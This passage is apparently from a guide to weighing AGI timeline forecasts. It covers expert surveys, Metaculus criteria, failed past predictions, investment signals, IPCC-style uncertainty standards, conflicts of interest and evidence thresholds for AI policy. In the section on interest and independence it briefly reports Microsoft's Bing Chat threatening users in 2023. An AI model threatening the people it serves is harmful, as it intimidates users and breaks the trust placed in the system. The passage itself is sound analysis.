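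The change over time is more informative than any of these dates, since AI Impacts kept its questions nearly the same. The date for every task moved 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024, almost all of it after 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that a group surveyed in both 2016 and 2019 had moved its median later, from 2062 to 2076. The large shift towards earlier dates followed the launch of ChatGPT, so researchers seem to have reacted to progress in language models more than they anticipated it.

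Most respondents are not specialists in this question, and in 2023 only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. Campaigners are therefore unlikely to have dominated the sample, but many of the answers were probably quick guesses. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that the people who replied held unusual views and found no large effect. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

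### Panels, polls and interviews

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their answers from April and May 2026. AGI here means a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

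The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' overall chance by 2050 is therefore only about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Their conditional chances of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 correspond to 20% and 60% overall, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These overall figures are rough, since they come from multiplying medians that may belong to different people.

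The question is also about a future vote. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an earlier report because of how it presented a question of this kind. Someone who expects 30% of a panel to call progress rapid may be almost certain that the majority will not, so an expected share of votes can't be read as a probability.

A median also hides the spread of opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If half of a panel were sure of 2030 and half were sure of 2070, the midpoint would be 2050, a date none of them expected.

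In a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, rightly presents this as support for LeCun's view that larger language models won't be enough. The poll is also often cited against short timelines, but the question covered only one route to AGI and gave no date. A researcher who expected a new learning method in 2027 and AGI in 2028 could have answered with the majority.

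A small poll from October 2026 shows that people do combine these views. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. Of these, 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, yet 22% said it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is too small to represent the field. The poll also defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, which is a much easier standard to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's.

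Interviews provide experts' reasons as well as numbers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about automating their own work. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI masters coding and then research, but they disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

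That 80% isn't an estimate for the whole profession, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and recruited ten through contacts and recommendations. The divide between companies and universities is also hard to interpret. Company staff may know more, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that people who are optimistic about present methods are more likely to join those companies.

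### What Metaculus asks

Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts, revise them at any time and receive scores when the answers are known. On 26 July 2026, its median forecast was August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI. Each question has its own set of tests, and a single system must pass every test in the set.

| Question | Median | What the system must do |
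|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | August 2028 | Pass a text-based Turing test; score 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns; match the 75th percentile of students on a school mathematics exam; explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play |
| General AI | October 2032 | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound; assemble a complicated model car using robotic equipment; average 90% on questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each; solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |

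Neither question requires the system to do anyone's job. A system could meet the 2032 criteria and still fall far short of the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. It could also replace most office workers but fail the 2032 criteria because no robot could build the car. The 18-year gap between 2032 and 2050 is therefore partly due to different definitions.

Metaculus forecasts of when AGI will arrive have also moved a lot. Grace and colleagues cite a median forecast of 2039 as of 2023, and of 2031 as of 2025. Participants have a reason to be careful because their forecasts are scored, but nobody can score their forecasts of AGI's arrival until it happens.

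### Predictions that came too early

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and he was wrong by a much wider margin.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from a larger collection going back to 1950. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to both those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed. A date 20 years away is close enough to interest people but too far away to be proved wrong soon.

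The data behind this finding are weak. Armstrong and Sotala relied on statements that people had chosen to make in public, and someone who expects AI in 200 years has little reason to announce it. They also had to turn vague remarks into single dates. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts directly in 2012 and 2013, the median date for a 50% chance of AI was between 2040 and 2050, about 30 years or more ahead. Their survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025), asked about AI that could do most professions as well as a typical human, which is an easier definition to meet than the one AI Impacts used.

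The AI Impacts surveys don't show a date that stays 20 years away either, since their forecast fell from 45 years away to 18. This drop doesn't prove the latest forecast right, but a critic can't dismiss that forecast by saying that AGI has always been 20 years off.

Company leaders have made bolder predictions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. He was wrong on any demanding definition. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, so his prediction has until the end of 2027 to come true.

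### Predictions that came too late

Recent forecasts of AI test scores, by contrast, have mostly been too low. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, using 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers three tests, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts had put the chances of models scoring at least as high as they did at 21%, 25% and 44%, while superforecasters had put them at 9%, 7% and 20%.

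All three wrong forecasts were about tests of the same kind of model over the same years, so one mistaken belief about how fast language models would improve could explain them all.

The mistake seems to have persisted. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The same experts' median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030. Together, these forecasts imply that the horizon would more than double in eight months and then take about three years to double again. Predicting such a slowdown would be reasonable if the experts had a specific cause in mind, but they may only be in the habit of expecting fast trends to end soon.

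Experts have also misjudged which abilities would come first. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts later gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the proof of one such problem, the Riemann hypothesis, reported in November 2026 stands, AI reached that milestone within about 15 months of the forecast. If the 60% is spread evenly over the years to 2040, the chance of this happening so soon was only about 5%.

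Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. AI Impacts asked researchers about 18 tasks in both 2016 and the later surveys, and their predictions for 15 of them moved to later dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that the combined forecast in an exercise for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on company revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The participants probably follow AI closely, which may be why they did better on benchmarks.

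### Investment as a signal

Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI hardware, and Sarma and colleagues treat this as evidence because investors are making informed bets with their own money. Survey respondents, by contrast, don't lose money if they are wrong.

Spending on AI data centres doesn't show how likely investors think AGI is. If a $100 billion investment would return $2 trillion with AGI and nothing without it, a 5% chance of AGI is enough to break even on average. Data centres also earn money from ordinary products, so an investor may build them without expecting AGI.

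Barfield points out that executives' predictions of AGI help justify spending on AI. Anyone who cites that spending as support for the predictions is counting the executives' opinion twice. A start-up founder interviewed by Field and colleagues described companies that "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and therefore have to manage investors' expectations. That gives them a motive to sound confident, though they may also believe what they say.

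Investment can still make AGI arrive sooner, because money buys compute. It therefore counts towards the resources available to a route, but deserves little weight as an independent opinion about whether the route will succeed.

Bond markets might be a better source, since bond buyers don't need to promote AI. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that people who expect to be much richer or dead soon have less reason to save, which should raise long-term interest rates, adjusted for inflation. Rates at the time were too low for investors to be expecting either outcome soon. The argument works only if enough investors have considered the possibility, and the surveys suggest that even most AI researchers haven't thought about it much.

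### Using an expert forecast

Before relying on a forecast, an assessor should check who the experts were, what they were asked and when, and how accurate their forecasts on similar questions have been. These checks apply, for example, to the claim that "experts expect AGI around 2050", which is based on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

- The question concerned a commercial system, with a limit on its cost and a vote to decide whether it counts. A laboratory could have the capability years earlier. The date also leaves out the 20% chance that the vote doesn't happen this century.
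- The answers date from April and May 2026, before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up.
- Many of the experts don't build AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists among 277 experts, along with 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers. Economists may be better than computer scientists at judging costs and adoption, but they have less direct knowledge of how models improve.
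- The panel's forecast for METR's tasks was nearly overtaken within weeks, and similar groups underestimated language models in 2022.

These checks give some reason to expect the capability before 2050, but they don't supply a corrected date. Forecasts that were too slow by a factor of two on benchmarks won't necessarily be too slow by the same factor on every office job, where reliability and cost also matter. An assessor can widen the range towards earlier years and give more weight to people who have predicted well on questions closer to the claim.

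The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a plan to find the panellists who were most accurate on benchmark questions and see what they believe about other topics. If the same panellists stay accurate over several rounds and expect AGI much earlier than the rest, that would be a better reason to revise a forecast of when AGI will arrive than another poll of the whole field.

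## Judging a finished assessment

Most readers of a finished assessment can't redo its trends, models and surveys, but they can check how its writers worked. Climate science has well-developed rules for this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises climate research for governments, and its many authors have to express uncertainty in the same way. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how. Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 guide for Open Philanthropy suits smaller projects. He recommends "reasoning transparency", which means writing so that readers can tell how much an analysis should change their minds.

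### Ten standards

| Standard | Reason for it | Sign that a writer has broken it |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable target | Otherwise almost any future counts as success | "Superintelligence" has no definition, or its meaning shifts between evidence and conclusion |
| A stated strength of claim | "Possible", "affordable" and "by 2030" need different evidence | An argument from physics ends in a date |
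| A mechanism in steps | Readers can test a step but not a slogan | "AI improves itself", with no account of what gets faster |
| Each step marked as observed, extrapolated, modelled or assumed | A guess placed between two measurements looks like a third | The tone is equally confident throughout |
| Primary sources | Warnings drop out as people repeat a result | Citations lead to news stories about other news stories |
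| Independent replication | A team can repeat its own mistake | All the support comes from one group or one dataset |
| Comparable measurements | A new harness or task set can look like progress | Scores from different test versions form one line |
| Sensitivity to inputs | A small error can move a date by decades | A single date, with nothing on what would change it |
| The strongest objections answered | Any case looks good against a weak opponent | Replies only to careless critics |
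| Observations named in advance | Otherwise a writer can explain away any result | Fast progress and slow progress both confirm the claim |

Published guidance covers about half of these. Muehlhauser asks writers to cite primary sources and say what could change their minds. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to say exactly what they are predicting and outsiders to replicate influential models and vary their inputs. The IPCC also requires its writers to state their confidence in any assumption that strongly affects a result.

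The other standards and the four labels for steps are a synthesis from cases such as the faulty scaling laws and GPT-6 Astra's two scores on one test. The labels show where *AI 2027* moves from trends to guesses. Labeling steps resembles Muehlhauser's advice to tell readers what kind of support a claim has, from careful study of the research to "a vague impression".

### Saying how sure one is

IPCC authors distinguish confidence from likelihood. Confidence, on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high", reflects the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. Likelihood is a probability, expressed in terms with fixed meanings. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "unlikely" at most 33%. Authors must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

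AI assessments rarely have such a scale. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from more than 100 experts and nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. In their summary, they say progress could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. A reader can't tell whether they give dramatic acceleration a 5% chance or a 50% chance.

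Under another IPCC rule, authors assessing a poorly understood quantity that could be positive or negative should give no confidence level and should explain what would produce each result. The returns to research, r, are a similar case because published estimates fall on both sides of 1. An assessor following the rule would report limited evidence and low agreement, then list what would put r above or below 1. This would reflect current knowledge more fairly than stating that r is 1.2.

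A finding that depends on another finding needs two judgements. Someone may have low confidence that AI will fully automate AI research by 2030, but high confidence that research would speed up for a while if it did. A single figure for both would hide the second judgement, which is more useful.

Muehlhauser gives an example of how to show that an estimate could easily change. Open Philanthropy once put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". Its staff thought further evidence could easily push the estimate below 10% but was very unlikely to push it below 1%. Muehlhauser also presents a charity review with 125 endnotes as a model, but he says that this much work isn't worthwhile for most analysts.

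### Weak validation

Weather forecasters have competing models and find out every day how accurate their forecasts were. Sarma and colleagues contrast this with AI forecasting, where one person or team usually builds each influential model and few others build competing models or check it for coding errors.

Tests of AI systems have had problems with independence too. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in a public ranking based on users' preferences, but released a different version. Neither case proves that a score was false, and OpenAI could have had the answers without training on them. But outsiders could not rule it out, so they had to trust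 the developer, which a benchmark is meant to make unnecessary.

Sarma and colleagues rate how robust various signals are, meaning how consistent and independent they are. They give a high rating to trends in compute and investment, a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, and a low rating to specific dates and forecasts of economic impact. They also rate the general shift towards earlier forecasts as highly robust, because surveys, prediction sites and compute models all moved the same way. That rating seems generous, because the people behind these three sources follow the same product launches and read one another's work. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and can make the same errors.

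### Three documents graded

The standards have to work on very different kinds of documents, so the table grades a long DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI* by Genewein and colleagues, and two short essays. In "The Intelligence Age" (September 2024), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days". Gary Marcus argued the opposite case in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (March 2022). In the table, "Yes" means a reader can find what the standard requires in the document itself.

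| Standard | *From AGI to ASI* | "The Intelligence Age" | "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Partly: precise, but nobody can run the comparison | No: no definition | Partly: lists failures, but doesn't define the wall |
| Strength of claim | Yes: further acceleration "cannot be ruled out" | Partly: "possible" by a rough date, then "confident" with none | Partly: the title is bolder than the argument |
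| Mechanism | Partly: four routes, but the step from compute to ability stays open | Partly: names scaling, but no steps | Partly: says what networks lack, but not why training can't supply it |
| Steps marked | Partly: separates trends from speculation | No | No |
| Primary sources | Yes | No | Yes |
| Replication | Partly: relies heavily on Epoch AI's data | No | Partly: mixes published tests with single chatbot replies |
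| Comparable measurements | Partly: joins results from image and language models | No: no measurements | Partly: one contest between methods, no series over time |
| Sensitivity | Partly: considers slower investment, but uses one growth rate | No | No |
| Objections | Yes: examines obstacles on every route | No: expects researchers to solve the remaining problems | Partly: answers the case for scaling |
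| Observations in advance | Partly: proposes things to track, but no result that would refute it | No | No |

DeepMind's paper meets these standards best, but partly because it claims so little. An outcome that "cannot be ruled out" could have a 2% chance or a 60% chance, so a cautious document can meet most of these standards without helping a government judge what to expect.

Genewein and colleagues' main projection also shows why sensitivity to inputs matters. They round yearly growth in effective compute down from 11.25-fold to 10-fold and project a 10-billion-fold increase over ten years. Without the rounding, the total increase would be more than three times as large. They warn that the true rate could be much higher or lower.

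Altman's essay is a short post for a general audience, so it's reasonable that it has no sensitivity table. If "a few thousand" days means between 2,000 and 5,000, his date falls between 2030 and 2038. He may be right, and he has seen results that outsiders haven't. The essay gets low grades only because a reader who doubts him will find almost nothing in it to check.

Marcus cites far more evidence, but he and Altman fail some of the same standards. Neither marks which steps are guesses, tests his inputs or names a result that would change his mind. Two months after he wrote, Marcus did much better on the last standard by offering Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that by the end of 2029 AI would fail at least three of five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Models improved greatly in the years that followed, although some faults he had described,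 such as invented facts, lasted a long time.

Adding up the grades would be a mistake because the standards aren't equally important. A missing target matters far more than a missing page number, for example, because without a target there is nothing to assess.

### Interest and independence

People who make claims about AI's future may be sincere and still have a stake in the conclusion. Companies that sell AI benefit if people believe much stronger systems are coming. Groups that raise money to warn about AI would struggle to raise it if the danger looked small, and a critic who has spent years saying the technology doesn't work would be embarrassed to admit that it does.

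Interest lowers the weight of testimony because an interested person might have said the same thing anyway. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that superintelligence is near. An executive who needs investors would announce it with a probability of 0.9 if it were near, and 0.8 if it weren't. The rule for updating is:

> new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

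The old odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.9 ÷ 0.8 gives 0.28, or a probability of 22%, so the announcement has barely raised the estimate from 20%. If someone with nothing to gain had only a 0.3 probability of making the same statement when it was false, hearing it from that person should raise the reader's estimate to 43%.

Data from AI companies can be useful evidence because other people can check them. A proof in Lean, for example, is valid or invalid regardless of who wrote it. Rejecting everything from companies would also leave very little evidence about AI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025).

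A company's interests do affect which data it publishes. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, as Casper and colleagues point out, never published a report on what had caused it. They also quote lawyers who warn companies against writing down the dangers of their own products. A result that a company publishes may therefore be true but only one of several it obtained, and a reader should ask what else the company must have measured.

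The direction of a bias can be hard to guess. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, Cotra's forecast and Davidson's takeoff model all came from Open Philanthropy, which had already made the risks of advanced AI a funding priority. The growth rates in Cotra's forecast turned out to be far too low, even though one might expect such a funder to favour alarmingly early dates. A company's interests can also conflict, because high figures for automated research impress investors but may invite regulation.

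Definitions need the same scrutiny as numbers. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition of AGI is less suitable as a public standard if its author profits from it, though that doesn't make it false. He recommends asking who wrote the definition, who decides whether a system meets it and who may change it later. If one company fills all three roles, its announcement that AGI has arrived is only testimony.

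Disclosure takes little effort and helps readers decide how much to discount an assessment. Muehlhauser, for example, told readers of his report on consciousness that he had held its four main assumptions before he began. A critic of AI could list their past predictions, including the wrong ones.

### Peer review and speed

Peer review takes months or years, and AI can change a lot in that time. AI Impacts collected the answers to one of its surveys in 2023, but the journal article appeared in October 2025, after the organisation had collected the answers to its next survey.

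Even a fast review process can fall behind. The International AI Safety Report goes first to outside specialists, then to a panel of government nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The February 2026 edition says AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. If "reliably" means about 80% of the time, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested that spring, could complete tasks six times as long.

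Peer review also misses errors. The Chinchilla scaling law appeared at a leading conference with badly fitted constants, and a journal published the supposed proof that nobody can learn a human-like mind from data. Outsiders found both mistakes after publication, the first by reconstructing the data and the second by working through the proof. Public access to the data and code is often a better guide to a paper's reliability than the name of the journal.

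The International AI Safety Report's writing group includes both Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to change the world slowly, and Tom Davidson, who has modelled an intelligence explosion. A factual statement that both can accept has faced more hostile scrutiny than most papers get from a journal's two or three anonymous reviewers. But such a group may agree only on cautious wording, such as the summary's description of three different futures as plausible.

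For a benchmark result or a time horizon, a recent preprint with open data is usually more useful than a reviewed paper about last year's models. Peer review suits claims that don't go out of date, such as a proof of impossibility or an estimate of the number of synapses in the brain.

### How much evidence action requires

Governments often have to act before the evidence is good. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." Early rules may be useless and hard to remove, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

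In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policies that commit a government heavily should rest on strong evidence of risk. Bad rules also harm people, and a law based on speculation may address a danger that never appears. Casper and colleagues reply that setting the standard too high can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. If only companies can see what their models do, and no law makes them report it, a government that waits for public evidence may never get it. They add that a clean record proves little about rare disasters, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

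Much of Casper and colleagues' answer depends on separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing a certain kind of model. Process rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to register large models, report accidents or let outsiders test for dangers. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures.

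One paper compares calls for more evidence to tobacco companies' demands for proof, which were meant to delay regulation. The comparison is fair as a warning but weak as an argument about AI. By the mid-1960s doctors had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry was denying it, whereas the evidence for several of the gravest AI risks is incomplete. The paper's example of the ozone layer is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction gave them a reason to look.

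Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 co-authors had ties to AI companies that the 2024 article didn't disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had founded companies. Readers deserved to know that, and a 2025 version lists such ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong.

The two sides have since moved closer. Bommasani's group now also wants governments to speed up the production of evidence, through testing before release, more disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers. The two sides still disagree mainly about how strong the evidence must be before a government restricts what companies build. Casper and colleagues are persuasive about registration, which costs little. They are less persuasive about their whole list, because independent risk assessments cost much more than registration, and small developers would find them hardest to afford.

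### Believing a claim and preparing for it

A person can think that a claim is probably false and still have good reason to prepare for it, as people do when they insure a house against fire. The test for a measure is:

> prepare if probability > cost of the measure ÷ harm it would avoid

Suppose that AGI arriving within ten years would do $200 billion of avoidable harm to an unprepared country. The figures are invented.

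| Measure | Cost | Harm avoided if AGI arrives | Worthwhile if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing teams and emergency plans | $2 billion | $100 billion | 2% |
| A long halt to large training runs | $60 billion | $160 billion | 37.5% |

A minister who gives AGI within ten years a 10% chance should pay for the testing teams, which would cost $2 billion and save $10 billion on average. The same minister should reject the halt, which would cost $60 billion and save $16 billion on average. Neither decision requires believing that AGI is coming. Scientists often demand 95% confidence before they accept a result, to avoid false alarms, but a planner also has to consider the harm from missing a real danger.

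The calculation is easy to abuse. If someone raises the estimate of harm avoided from $100 billion to $100 trillion, the threshold for spending $2 billion falls from 2% to 0.002%, and nobody can estimate a probability that finely. Sarma and colleagues point out that this reasoning can justify almost any precaution. They add that the losses from acting too soon are easy to overlook, because they include companies that nobody founded and research that nobody started. A measure can also do harm, which should be counted against it. For example, rules that only large companies can afford to follow may leave a few of them in control of the technology.

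Policymakers can begin with measures that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by an unexpected route, such as hiring technical staff in government and developing the ability to test AI systems. More expensive measures can wait for evidence, but the evidence needed depends on the measure. Protection against a model that could help to design a pathogen has to be ready by the time the model exists. Help for workers can wait for actual job losses, but only if the government has already built the unemployment and retraining systems to deliver it, which takes years.
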